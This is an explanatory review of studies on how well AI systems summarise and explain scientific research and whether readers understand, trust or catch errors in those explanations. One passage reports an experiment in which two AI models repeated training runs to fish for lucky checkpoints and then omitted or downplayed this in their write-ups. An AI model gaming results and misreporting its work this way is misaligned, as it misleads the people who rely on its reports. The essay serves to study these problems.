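For most of the summaries they studied, Peters and Chin-Yee judged accuracy against the paper's abstract. That standard is too lenient if the paper's caveats appear only after the abstract.

Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, compared how strongly different sections of papers state the main result, using eight journals in subjects from farming and chemistry to the humanities. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B read each article, identified its main result and rated the strength of the claim from 1 to 10 in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. Just over 14,000 articles had all three ratings. In six of the eight journals, including the one on healthcare, the claim was weakest in the discussion, where authors usually explain what might be wrong with their result. The humanities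 and social science journals showed little difference between sections.

No person checked the ratings. Thelwall argues that this was unnecessary because the question is how strong a model rates a claim to be, since the model will then repeat it. This is reasonable for predicting what models will write, but it leaves open whether human readers would also find the abstracts overconfident. All the journals belong to one publisher, MDPI. Thelwall also did not ask any model to write a summary from an abstract alone, so the study supports a plausible mechanism but does not measure its effect.

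People who read only the abstract, as busy doctors have done for decades, face the same problem. But Thelwall points out that they at least know that the rest went unread, while users of a model often do not.

### What a summary leaves out

A suspicious reader can question an overgeneralised claim because it is on the page, but a reader is much less likely to spot an omission, such as the missing age limit in the family doctor's case.

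Newer models seem to leave things out far more often than they make things up. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026) compares four models with a panel of specialists on 24 papers about whether a virus related to one in mice causes breast cancer in people. The models and three specialists per paper answered the same long questionnaire about what the paper had found and how strong its evidence was. The researchers then examined 75 of each model's written answers. They found no invented or distorted statements from the two larger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, and seven from GPT-5 Nano, one of which came from misreading a simple table. But they counted 67 omissions for GPT-5 and 68 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

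The number of omissions overstates the models' shortcomings, because the researchers compared each AI answer with a combined answer from three specialists. The specialists had often noticed different things, so any one of them would have fallen short of the combined answer too. In 62 of GPT-5's answers and 51 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, the models also made points that the paper supported and all three specialists had missed. Most omissions were minor. The serious ones concerned methods, where the models often left out the sample size, the country of the study or possible errors in the paper, details a doctor needs to decide whether a result applies to a patient.

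Finding no distortions in 75 answers is a good result, but it does not show that the true rate is zero. A model that distorted 4% of its answers would have about a one in twenty chance of producing 75 without a distortion. Both larger models also made mistakes in other parts of the questionnaire. When the researchers asked about contradictions within a paper, GPT-5 reported two that it had invented or misread, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported one. Between them, the two models also found eight real contradictions that the human evaluator had missed. GPT-5 found only one of the 13 contradictions that the evaluator had spotted. It found 12 when given just the relevant passages, so it could recognise them but had trouble finding them in a full-length paper.

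Gemini 2.5 Pro also overstated what the evidence proved, which a model can do even when it reports every fact in a paper correctly. One of the papers compared changes in mouse populations with rates of breast cancer. Such a comparison can suggest a link but cannot show that a virus causes the disease. The two Gemini models nevertheless gave the paper 8 and 10 out of 10 on a list of criteria for causation.

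The questionnaire probably helped the models, because it included direct questions about limitations and methods. Someone who types "summarise this paper" may get a summary that leaves them out. The doctor would do better to ask who took part in the trial, who was excluded and what the authors thought might be wrong with it.

An account can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which two recent models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to invent a new method for training AI and then reported on their work. Neither came close to the human-designed method that Epoch AI used as a benchmark. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5's notes described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints"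 (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the models' methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work the methods drew on, or that the methods had little effect.

Owen and Bye could see this because they had the full record of the experiments, which a reader of the write-up would not have. The models were reporting on a task they had been trying to succeed at, whereas a model summarizing someone else's drug trial has no comparable success to report. But these models are much newer than the ones Peters and Chin-Yee tested, and a reader who trusted the write-ups would have believed that both models had made a discovery. Human researchers also report their best results and leave out failed attempts, which is one reason other scientists ask to see the data.

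### Answers that scientists preferred

The best evidence that AI can explain research better than experts comes from OpenScholar, a system that answers questions about the scientific literature. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) developed it with several universities. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) first described it in *OpenScholar*, and Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced that *Nature* had accepted the work.

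OpenScholar searches a store of 45 million open-access papers, divided into 250-word passages. A second program ranks the passages by how well they fit the question, giving some extra weight to frequently cited papers. A language model then drafts an answer with a reference for each point. The model writes up to three comments on its draft, for example that it has missed a type of study. It then searches again if necessary and revises the draft. Finally, it checks that the claims that need a source have one.

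Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers answered questions in their own fields, taking about an hour over each. Sixteen scientists then compared 108 of these answers with AI answers to the same questions. They preferred OpenScholar's answer to the expert's 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o as its language model, and 51% of the time when it used a much smaller model that Asai and colleagues had trained. They preferred GPT-4o's answer only 31% of the time when it worked without the papers. On its own, GPT-4o also invented between 78% and 90% of its citations, whereas OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as the experts'. Since access to the literature improved GPT-4o's results so much, it may matter as much as a model's capability.

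OpenScholar's answers were also much longer. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'*, they averaged 706 or 1,447 words depending on the version, compared with 424 for the experts, and the researchers attributed the preference mainly to greater breadth and depth. A longer answer can impress judges without helping readers, and the judges' preferences don't measure how many errors an answer contains. Still, the judges were scientists, who were far better able to recognise a bad answer than the hurried evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Covering more of the relevant studies also makes an answer better, since omission is the most common fault of AI explanations.

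The experts could no doubt have written fuller answers in a day than in an hour. But hardly any applied user can get even an hour of a specialist's time for a single question, so the comparison is also generous to the human side. It used models from 2024, and a similar system built on a current model would probably do better. According to Nature Asia (2026), Asai and colleagues think such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of research literature.

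### Knowing what not to read

The questions put to OpenScholar had answers in the literature, which the system had to find and combine. Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent 45 years among physicists who study gravitational waves, thinks expertise also involves knowledge that the literature does not contain. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue that specialists learn which papers to ignore by talking with colleagues face to face over many years, and can dismiss a fringe theory without working through its equations. In their view, a model has only the text, and it usually repeats mainstream science because mainstream science makes up most of the technical writing on the internet. If that balance changed, they think, the model would repeat something else.

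To demonstrate the danger, two physicists on the team chose 20 papers from viXra, a website that hosts work outside the scientific mainstream. Half were about gravitational waves and half about the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetic forces and that no accepted theory predicts. The team loaded each set into its own customised version of ChatGPT and told it to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. When asked whether a deeper law could explain the constant, the fine-structure version answered yes and listed ten explanations, including the golden ratio and the packing of spheres. The physicists scored most of the two versions' answers between 0 and 2 out of 10. The team members who were not physicists could not have told that the answers were wrong without help.

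Ordinary ChatGPT 5.1 answered the same 11 questions and received marks between 6 and 10, averaging nearly 8. The wrong answers came from a program that Collins and colleagues had instructed to give them. They acknowledge that nobody is likely to come across it by accident. Their demonstration shows that someone with no access to a model's training could build a convincing false expert in a few days. It does not show that ordinary models confuse fringe physics with the real thing, and the marks for ordinary ChatGPT suggest they don't.

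Two informal trials with ordinary models better support Collins and colleagues' argument. In one, they asked several models to write up a supposed discovery by LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory, of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses circling a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Neutron stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two models noticed the problem. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected such a pair, because its waves would be too low in frequency. In the other trial, some models suggested turning the detector to face the source, although its arms are kilometres long and fixed to the ground. Collins and colleagues did not score these answers, and two prompts are very little evidence. In the first trial, they also asked for a write-up, not an opinion on whether the discovery was possible, and a model that follows instructions will tend to write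 it.

The argument about community has force, but some of what a community knows is published. Citations, retractions, review articles and published criticism show which work specialists take seriously, and OpenScholar favours well-cited papers. These signals are weakest for new results, which nobody has had time to cite or criticise, and in small fields where people mostly express their doubts in conversation. If many good papers address a question, an AI system that can search them will often give a fuller answer than a junior specialist can write in an hour. A specialist has the advantage when the question rests on a false premise or most of the papers on it are poor, because they know something is wrong before looking anything up. An applied user often cannot tell which kind of question they have asked.

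### From the text to the reader

To find out what people take away from an explanation, researchers have to give it to readers and ask them questions, because comparing texts cannot show this. Coders can establish that a summary of the dulaglutide trial left out that the trial lasted 26 weeks, but not whether any doctor would have remembered it. A tired reader might remember only that the drug works, even after reading a faithful summary, while another might read the simple version and then ask the model how long the trial lasted. The scientists who preferred OpenScholar's answers were judging texts on subjects they already knew, and nobody tested whether a newcomer learned more from 1,447 words than from 424.

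## Experiments on what readers understand and whom they trust

Several research teams have randomly assigned people to read either an AI or a human account of the same research, then tested both groups in the same way. Because the assignment is random, if one group answers better, the text is probably the reason.

### GPT-4 against scientists' own summaries

*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a general science journal, asks researchers for a "significance statement" that a scientist from another field could follow. Markowitz (2024), in *From complexity to clarity*, compared 34,584 of these statements with the abstracts of the same papers and found the statements only slightly simpler. Markowitz then gave 800 of the abstracts to GPT-4, along with the journal's description of what a statement should contain. About 76% of the words in GPT-4's statements were everyday ones,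 compared with 70% in the researchers' own. GPT-4's statements also scored slightly better on a readability formula based on word and sentence length (18 versus 13), but both scores are below 30, the range for advanced readers.

In one experiment, 274 people in the United States each read three statements and rated the scientists behind them from 1 to 7. When GPT-4 had written the statement, readers rated the scientists as more trustworthy (4.70 against 4.42) and more credible, but slightly less intelligent (5.00 against 5.15). Markowitz repeated the ratings with 250 new people and 20 papers instead of five. Readers again rated the scientists as less intelligent, but the difference in trust was smaller (4.71 against 4.64) and could easily be chance.

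The larger experiment also tested comprehension. After each statement, readers answered one multiple-choice question and then summarised the study in their own words without the text in front of them. Readers of GPT-4's statements got marks more than a quarter higher for their summaries. They also did slightly better on the multiple-choice question, but chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in nine. The evidence for better comprehension therefore comes mostly from the summaries, which were marked by GPT-4 and a later version, GPT-4o. Neither model was given information about which statement a reader had seen, but GPT-4 may still have given some summaries higher marks simply because they repeated its phrasing.

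Markowitz also chose the papers for which GPT-4 had used many more everyday words than the researchers did. The experiments therefore compare plain writing with technical writing as much as they compare AI with people, and a researcher who wrote as plainly might have done as well.

### Equal ratings but unequal understanding

Guo, Sohn and colleagues used the same model and found the opposite in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (2025). They took 50 biomedical abstracts that already had a plain language summary, a short account for readers without training in the field. GPT-4 wrote six more summaries of each abstract, following instructions that stressed different qualities, such as simplicity or faithfulness. The team then recruited 150 people without medical training through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

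Each person read one version of a summary and answered three multiple-choice questions about why the researchers did the study, how they did it and what they found. The readers also rated the summary and, once it had disappeared from the screen, wrote down what they remembered. They rated GPT-4's summaries about as highly as the human ones for simplicity, coherence, informativeness and faithfulness, but answered significantly more questions correctly after reading a human summary. The amount they recalled did not differ significantly between the two kinds of summary.

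Guo and colleagues do not know what made the human summaries easier to understand. Shorter words and sentences don't explain it, because GPT-4's summaries scored as easier on all three readability formulas. Background information may have helped. Writers of plain language summaries often add definitions and examples that the abstract lacks, and readers who felt a summary gave them the background they needed answered more questions correctly. However, readers rated only one of GPT-4's six versions significantly lower for background than the human summaries.

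The data are noisy. Only 459 of the 1,346 complete responses came from people who passed an attention check and finished neither unusually fast nor unusually slowly. Careless answers usually hide a difference rather than create one, so they are unlikely to explain the advantage of the human summaries. The questions are a more serious concern. Another model, LLaMA 3, wrote them and people reviewed them, but Guo and colleagues do not specify whether LLaMA 3 worked from the abstracts or from the human summaries. If it used the human summaries, the questions would have favoured those summaries.

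The team also checked whether developers could replace readers with automatic scores, which are much cheaper. Many of these scores count how many words a summary shares with one that a person wrote. About half of the ten scores they tried predicted how well people answered in the full data, but only QAEval did in the 459 more reliable responses. QAEval turns a reference text into questions and checks whether a program can find the answers in the summary. Of the ten, it comes closest to what the human readers had to do, which may be why it worked best.

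### The HIET-1 trial

Cochrane, an international organisation, publishes reviews that combine the results of trials of a treatment, and each review has a plain language summary. In *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*, Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026) report HIET-1, the largest of these experiments. They randomly assigned 465 adults to read either three published Cochrane summaries or three that people had produced with ChatGPT from the same reviews.

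The ChatGPT summaries went through far more checking than the answers users get. Devane, Pope and colleagues (2025) set out the procedure in a protocol with the same title. ChatGPT would receive the text of the review, or its main sections if the full text was too long, but not the existing summary. Two experts would check the draft against a list of requirements and ask for up to three rounds of revision. An expert would then edit the result, a member of the public would read it for clarity, and another expert would check it again. During this process, the team found and corrected numerical errors.

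Readers answered ten multiple-choice questions about each summary, including some on the treatment's benefits and unwanted effects, the limits of the evidence and how up to date it was. The team analysed the answers of 453 people. On average, readers of the AI-assisted summaries got 88.9% right and readers of the human ones 89.0%. The two groups also had similar trust in what they had read, at 3.98 and 3.91 out of 5. Experts compared the six summaries with the full reviews and found that all of them met the standards for quality and safety.

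A small or careless study can also produce scores this similar by missing a real difference. To guard against this, Devane and colleagues ran a non-inferiority trial, which is designed to rule out that one option is worse than another by more than a margin set in advance. Their margin was 10 percentage points, or one question out of ten. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.9 points worse with the AI-assisted summaries to 2.0 points better. Even at the unfavourable end, readers would lose only about a fifth of a question, so the AI-assisted summaries passed easily. A much smaller trial with the same average scores but an interval from 14 points worse to 14 points better would have failed.

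Devane and colleagues stated their rule in terms of the interval's upper end. The lower end matters when a higher score is better, but both ends are so far inside the margin that the conclusion stands. The result is also much more precise than the margin required. A 10-point margin would be hard to defend if the lost question were the one about side effects, but the AI-assisted summaries would have passed with a 2-point margin.

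The same method gave a less favourable result for readability, although the averages were again close. Readers needed 8.2 years of American schooling for the AI-assisted summaries and 8.4 for the human ones. But with only three texts on each side, the interval was wide enough to include a disadvantage of 1.7 school years for the AI-assisted summaries, which exceeded the one-year margin. They failed this test because the trial had too few texts to settle the question, and the trial did not show that they were harder to read.

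The comprehension test may have been too easy to separate a good summary from an excellent one. The team had expected scores of about 80%, and readers who already score 89% have little room to improve. No group answered the questions without reading a summary, so some correct answers may have come from general knowledge or guessing. The trial also excluded people who rated their English reading below 7 out of 10, and they might benefit most from a clearer text.

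HIET-1 is good evidence that people working with ChatGPT can produce summaries that readers understand as well as Cochrane's own. It didn't measure how well readers would have understood ChatGPT's first drafts, or what they would have believed after reading the wrong numbers in them. Such errors were common in earlier work. In *The use of a large language models to create plain language summaries*, three of ten AI summaries of evidence reviews gave the wrong total number of participants. A reader could get full marks on a comprehension test of such a summary and still be misinformed. Devane and colleagues also didn't show that their method saves time, because nobody had recorded how long the original Cochrane summaries took to write.

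The University of Galway, where Devane works, has also run a podcast trial, HIET-2. The researchers first planned to compare AI-assisted podcasts with written summaries, but in February 2026 they replaced the summaries with podcasts by human presenters. This comparison is fairer because both groups listen to a podcast. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Helping people understand health research* (2025), lists it as completed but gives no results.

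### Raw ChatGPT output and the people who rated it

In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, the Danish team of Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o the abstracts of 18 recent Cochrane reviews and kept its first answer each time, uncorrected. Thirteen people then rated these summaries and the published ones without knowing which were which.

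ChatGPT's summaries got higher ratings than the human-written ones for information, level of detail and readability. The raters thought 64% of ChatGPT's summaries were good enough to submit with the review, compared with 36% of the human ones. Two of the raters, from a Cochrane editorial group, also checked every summary against a list of quality criteria. They judged that 64% of ChatGPT's summaries described the limits of the evidence sufficiently, compared with 36% of the human ones. This advantage matters because AI summaries of single studies often omit such limits.

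The two Cochrane raters were co-authors of the study, and they supplied about half of the overall ratings. The other 11 raters were laypeople the team found through personal contacts and social media. The team wrote a long prompt based on Cochrane's guidance and revised it when early versions led ChatGPT to invent or omit things, which is more work than most users would put into a prompt. The human authors may have followed Cochrane's guidance less closely, which would have given ChatGPT an advantage on a checklist drawn from it.

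Most importantly, nobody tested what the raters had understood. Guo and colleagues' readers also gave AI summaries good ratings, but then answered fewer questions correctly. The Danish ratings are good evidence that people like ChatGPT's summaries and would publish them, but not that readers learn as much from them.

### Guessing who wrote it

Readers might treat AI text more cautiously if they could recognise it, but in these experiments they mostly could not. In HIET-1, readers correctly identified 56% of the AI-assisted summaries, but they also said that 55% of the human summaries were AI-assisted.

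The Danish raters attributed 57% of ChatGPT's summaries to people, but only 38% of the summaries people had actually written. Markowitz's readers were also more inclined to believe that a person had written GPT-4's statements than the researchers' own. This is probably because readers associate plain, friendly writing with people and stiff writing with machines, while models now write more plainly than many scientists.

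Knowing the subject and knowing about AI do not seem to help readers much in telling whether AI wrote or edited a text. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) tested 69 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom had a doctorate or were working towards one. The team chose 150 machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT's release. For each paper, they used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to write a new abstract from the full text and to edit the original abstract. Half of the participants guessed whether each abstract was human-written, AI-written or AI-edited.

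Participants were right 35 times out of 98, about as often as random guessing among the three answers would produce. They recognised only 3 of the 33 abstracts the model had written on its own. One participant praised such an abstract as the work of "a well educated researcher who has a clear understanding of the problem". Others mistook clumsy English or a lack of results in human-written abstracts for signs of AI. Participants still said they were moderately confident in their guesses.

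The other half knew how each abstract was written. When they saw all three versions of an abstract side by side, 55% preferred the model-edited one, whereas the people who had to guess showed no clear preference. On a scale from −2 to 2, the informed group also gave higher trust scores than the guessing group to the human abstracts (0.78 against 0.38) and the edited ones (0.83 against 0.28). Akpinar and colleagues suggest that disclosing AI involvement may itself increase trust. However, the scores for fully AI-written abstracts barely differed between the groups, at 0.54 against 0.51. Looking for signs of AI may also have made the guessing group more suspicious of everything they read.

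A label does not necessarily make people more careful, either. In *Voices of Authority?!* (2026), 60 people listened to the same AI-generated educational podcast, and those told that it was AI-generated felt less need to check its facts. The experiment was small, but it gives a reason not to rely on labels alone.

Not knowing whether a person or an AI wrote a text does readers no harm if the text is accurate. But when AI and human texts tend to contain different kinds of errors, readers who can't tell them apart don't know which errors to look for. None of these experiments tested whether people could tell a correct summary from an incorrect one, which is a different skill from recognising AI writing.

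### Why the experiments disagree

| Study | AI text | Human text | Did people correct the AI text? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markowitz | GPT-4, from the abstract | Researchers' statements for scientists in other fields | No | Better free summaries after AI text; no clear difference in multiple choice |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4, from the abstract | Plain language summaries from biomedical journals | No | More correct multiple-choice answers after human text; similar ratings and recall |
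| Ágústsdóttir and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, from the abstract | Cochrane summaries | No | Higher ratings for AI text; no comprehension test |
| Devane and colleagues | ChatGPT, from the review | Cochrane summaries | Yes | Equal comprehension and trust |

Markowitz used GPT-4, as did Guo and colleagues, so the choice of model cannot explain why they disagree. The human texts they compared it with differed much more. Markowitz used PNAS statements, which are written for other scientists, and picked examples with especially few everyday words. Guo and colleagues used summaries that people had written for the public. GPT-4 may well have written more clearly than scientists addressing other scientists, but less clearly than people writing for the public.

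The two results also conflict less than they seem to, because the tests differed. Guo and colleagues found an advantage for human text on multiple-choice questions, where Markowitz found no clear difference. Markowitz's advantage for AI text was in what readers could write down afterwards, and Guo and colleagues found no clear difference there. Markowitz's markers judged the accuracy of readers' summaries, whereas Guo and colleagues only counted how many words a reader's notes shared with the text.

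HIET-1 used a later version of ChatGPT than the earlier comprehension tests did, gave it more than an abstract to work from, and had people correct the drafts. Any of these differences could explain why its AI-assisted summaries did as well as the human ones. To find out how much the corrections contributed, researchers would need a third group of readers who received the uncorrected drafts.

Whether AI writes more simply than researchers also depends on the task. *Not too long do read* (2025) compared very short AI summaries of papers with summaries by researchers. The AI summaries scored as harder to read on all seven readability formulas, harder even than the papers' abstracts. This may be because a model limited to a sentence or two has to pack in technical terms, whereas GPT-4 had up to 120 words for a PNAS significance statement.

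All four studies in the table used models from 2025 or earlier. Current models may explain research better, but higher ratings or simpler wording would not prove it.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Readers of research summaries are partly right about how well a text serves them. In Guo and colleagues' data, people who rated a summary as clearer or more faithful also answered slightly more questions correctly, but the connection was too weak for the ratings to show that the human summaries worked better. In Markowitz's larger experiment, readers of GPT-4's statements rated their own understanding almost a full point higher on a seven-point scale, but their advantage on the multiple-choice question was too small to rule out chance.

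In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from scientific and technical fields generally preferred GPT-4o-mini's simplified versions of summaries of research outside their own field, but noticed that some had become less precise. A patient who reads a simplified account of a treatment may have no way of noticing such a loss of precision.

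The gap between confidence and knowledge was widest among people who told Guo and colleagues that they were experts on a summary's topic. Only 21% of them answered all three questions correctly, compared with 53% of those who said they had never come across the topic. Most of the self-described experts probably weren't experts, since the team had excluded anyone with medical training or graduate courses in biology. They tended to spend less time on the task, and some may have clicked through it without much thought. People who think they already know a subject may read a summary too quickly to learn what the study found.

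## Experiments on whether people catch wrong explanations

To measure whether readers notice a wrong explanation, researchers have to know which explanations are wrong, so they often plant the errors themselves. They then count how many errors people report and measure how much the missed ones affect what people do next. Accepting a wrong answer from an AI is called overreliance. People could avoid it completely by rejecting every answer, so the better experiments also count how often people reject correct answers.

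### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test, reported in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* They built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics in a setting much like an online course, and programmed it to make particular factual errors about the topic each learner was studying. According to the university's own account, Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 participants included both college students and adult learners. They worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help at any time. They also had an online textbook and a search engine. Every chatbot answer had a button for reporting a problem, and the team paid a small bonus to encourage people to use it.

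Even so, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, while those whose chatbot made none got 60% to 66% of the same problems right. Undetected errors also lowered learners' confidence in their own ability.

Some people may have noticed an error and not bothered to press the button, but the fall in practice scores suggests that most believed what they read. Li and colleagues call their design quasi-experimental, which usually means that people were not assigned to groups entirely at random. Differences between the groups could therefore explain part of the gap in scores, but probably not a gap of 30 points or more.

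Many participants checked an answer only if it clashed with something they already knew. This works well for a statistician, but a beginner knows too little to notice when an answer is wrong. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, especially when the topic was new to them. Deferring to a better-informed source is often reasonable, as Hardwig argued, and these learners had no easy way to tell that this source was unreliable. Participants who trusted the chatbot less were more likely to report its errors correctly.

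People with little chatbot experience and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. When the chatbot was wrong, practice scores fell most among women and people who knew less statistics. Li suggests that teachers might wait to introduce such a chatbot until students have learned the basics. That would protect beginners from its errors but also deny them its help when they are most likely to be stuck.

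Li and colleagues chose the errors in their study, so it measures how well people detect mistakes, not how often chatbots make them. Audits of working systems give very different error rates. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a model commented on 70 students' answers to a mock statistics exam. The instructors had supplied the correct answers, but 167 of the model's 2,389 comments (7%) still contained an error, which the researchers defined as anything that might confuse or distract a student. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports factual errors in only five of the 3,617 messages that LearnLM, a Google model for teaching, drafted for pupils, and counts a stray foreign word as one of the five.

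If learners caught 15% of the errors in both cases, about 6% of the first system's comments would contain an uncaught error, compared with about 0.1% of the second's messages. Learners would have to catch 98% of the first system's errors to bring its rate of uncaught errors down to the second's. The two audits defined errors differently, so the real gap may be smaller, but no experiment has found a way to get beginners to catch that many errors. A more accurate model would therefore help beginners far more than better checking.

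### Shorter answers, stated doubt and warnings

The same team then tested two changes to the chatbot (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*). Shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, perhaps because a faulty step is easier to see with less text around it. But learners did not turn to other resources more often. Shorter answers therefore seem more useful for catching bad arguments than wrong facts. A reader has to open the paper to discover, for example, that the number of patients in a trial is false.

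The second change made the chatbot always express uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on how much they learned were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make the signal more credible and keep learners engaged when they use the chatbot less. Expressing uncertainty about every answer doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, and neither does constant fluency. The signal would be more useful if it varied with the chance of an error.

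*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, by Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, tested a single general warning of the kind many products carry. The study involved 270 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo, of whom 252 attended and were included in the analysis. They practised simultaneous equations with a program in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints. A pop-up message appeared three times. It told some pupils that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. It asked the others only to read his messages carefully.

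Pupils who saw the warning about Maddox requested more of Maddox's hints (1.09 per step) than the other group did (0.75). Both groups made about the same number of errors and took about the same time. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warned pupils may have wanted to clarify a hint they doubted, or may have become less sure of themselves.

The researchers wrote all of Maddox's hints in advance, and none contained a mistake, so the experiment could not test whether pupils would catch a wrong hint. It does show that a one-line warning can change behaviour. Nagashima and colleagues cite earlier research in which students learned more by correcting faulty worked examples than by studying only correct ones. An error may help someone who notices it and works out what went wrong, but few of the statistics learners did this.

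### Students who were asked to judge

Engineering students did much better in an experiment by Deutsch and Oca (2026), *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*. Deutsch and Oca first asked GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, 46 basic questions about mechanics, electricity and magnetism, 100 times each. The model was right 76% of the time in mechanics and 57% in electricity and magnetism. On two of the mechanics questions, it gave the same wrong answer all 100 times, so a student who checked the answer by asking again would have been falsely reassured. The model received each question as a screenshot and may have misread some of the diagrams.

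Deutsch and Oca then showed 38 students two of its wrong solutions and two of its right ones, each with a brief rationale. The students had taken or were taking courses in these subjects and were instructed not to use AI.

| Problem | GPT-5.1's solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, first | Wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism, first | Wrong | 4 | 34 |
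| Mechanics, second | Right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, second | Right | 26 | 12 |

The students accepted only 8% of the wrong solutions but rejected 21% of the right ones. (Deutsch and Oca write at one point that students were worse at rejecting wrong solutions, but their own counts show the opposite.) Unlike most of the statistics learners, these students already knew something about the subject. They also had to judge every solution, whereas Li and colleagues' participants were trying to learn statistics, and looking for errors was secondary. People in a third study, which Deutsch and Oca cite, missed nearly 40% of the errors in ChatGPT's answers to programming questions, a rate between those of the other two studies.

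The engineering students' suspicion would lead them to reject many right solutions if most solutions were right. Suppose they judged 1,000 solutions and 70 were wrong, about the error rate in the statistics exam. At the rates in the experiment, they would catch 64 of the wrong solutions but also reject 196 right ones, so three out of four rejections would be mistakes. Real users would probably relax after many right answers in a row and then miss more of the wrong ones.

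Students who used AI more frequently tended to judge fewer solutions correctly. Those who were more confident about spotting errors also tended to do slightly worse, but that result could be due to chance. Of the 22 mistakes, 16 were rejections of correct solutions, so heavy AI users may have been too suspicious rather than too gullible. With only 38 students and four problems, the correlation justifies little more than a larger study.

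### What an explanation adds to a recommendation

When a doctor asks a model whether a new drug suits a patient, the answer usually contains a recommendation and the reasons for it. Researchers can separate the two by showing some people only the recommendation.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, ran an experiment with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. They recruited 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, to decide which of 48 real proposals on health equity should advance to the next round. The evaluators made some decisions alone, some with GPT-4's pass-or-fail recommendation, and some with both the recommendation and GPT-4's written reasons.

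GPT-4's reasons made no difference when it failed a proposal on a factual criterion. But when it failed one on a matter of judgement, evaluators who read its reasons followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation. Experts were swayed as much as everyone else. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later account of the experiment which covers 3,002 decisions, reports that evaluators who saw the AI's recommendations, with or without reasons, made better decisions than those who had no AI help. Adding reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendations but did not improve their decisions further.

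The most recent version is less favourable to explanations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes it as finding that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. Evaluators who read the reasons were particularly likely to follow GPT-4 when it wrongly advised rejecting a proposal. In each version, recommendations without reasons helped, and adding reasons did not improve accuracy.

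"Wrongly" means that an independent panel of experts would have let the proposal through. Another panel might have chosen differently, and nobody knows which of the rejected projects would have succeeded. GPT-4's reasons did not always discourage thought. When GPT-4 failed a proposal on a factual criterion, evaluators who clicked around more overrode that decision more often, especially if they had its reasons. They may have found a flaw in those reasons, or disagreed from the start and looked for support.

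A task with known answers avoids the problem of relying on a panel. For *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict, from a short table of facts, whether a pupil had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants got no explanation, and the rest read one that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

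None of the explanations significantly changed how often people were right. People who read a neutral explanation followed the model more often than those who saw only its prediction. The extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. Marusich and colleagues also found that people with explanations followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and that the increase was at least as large for the wrong ones. They had not planned that analysis in advance, so it is less certain than the main result.

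A little algebra shows how people can follow a fairly accurate model more often without being right more often. Let *p* be the share of predictions that are right, *a* the rise in how often people follow the right ones, and *b* the rise in how often they follow the wrong ones. With only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong prediction gets the right answer, so

change in accuracy = *p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b*.

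Suppose, with invented figures, that explanations make people follow right predictions 3 percentage points more often and wrong ones 7 points more often. If the model is right 70% of the time, the gain and the loss cancel out at 2.1 points each. If it is right 95% of the time, the same changes raise people's accuracy by 2.5 points. Persuasive explanations can therefore improve people's decisions when the model is very accurate, even though they make people worse at spotting its mistakes.

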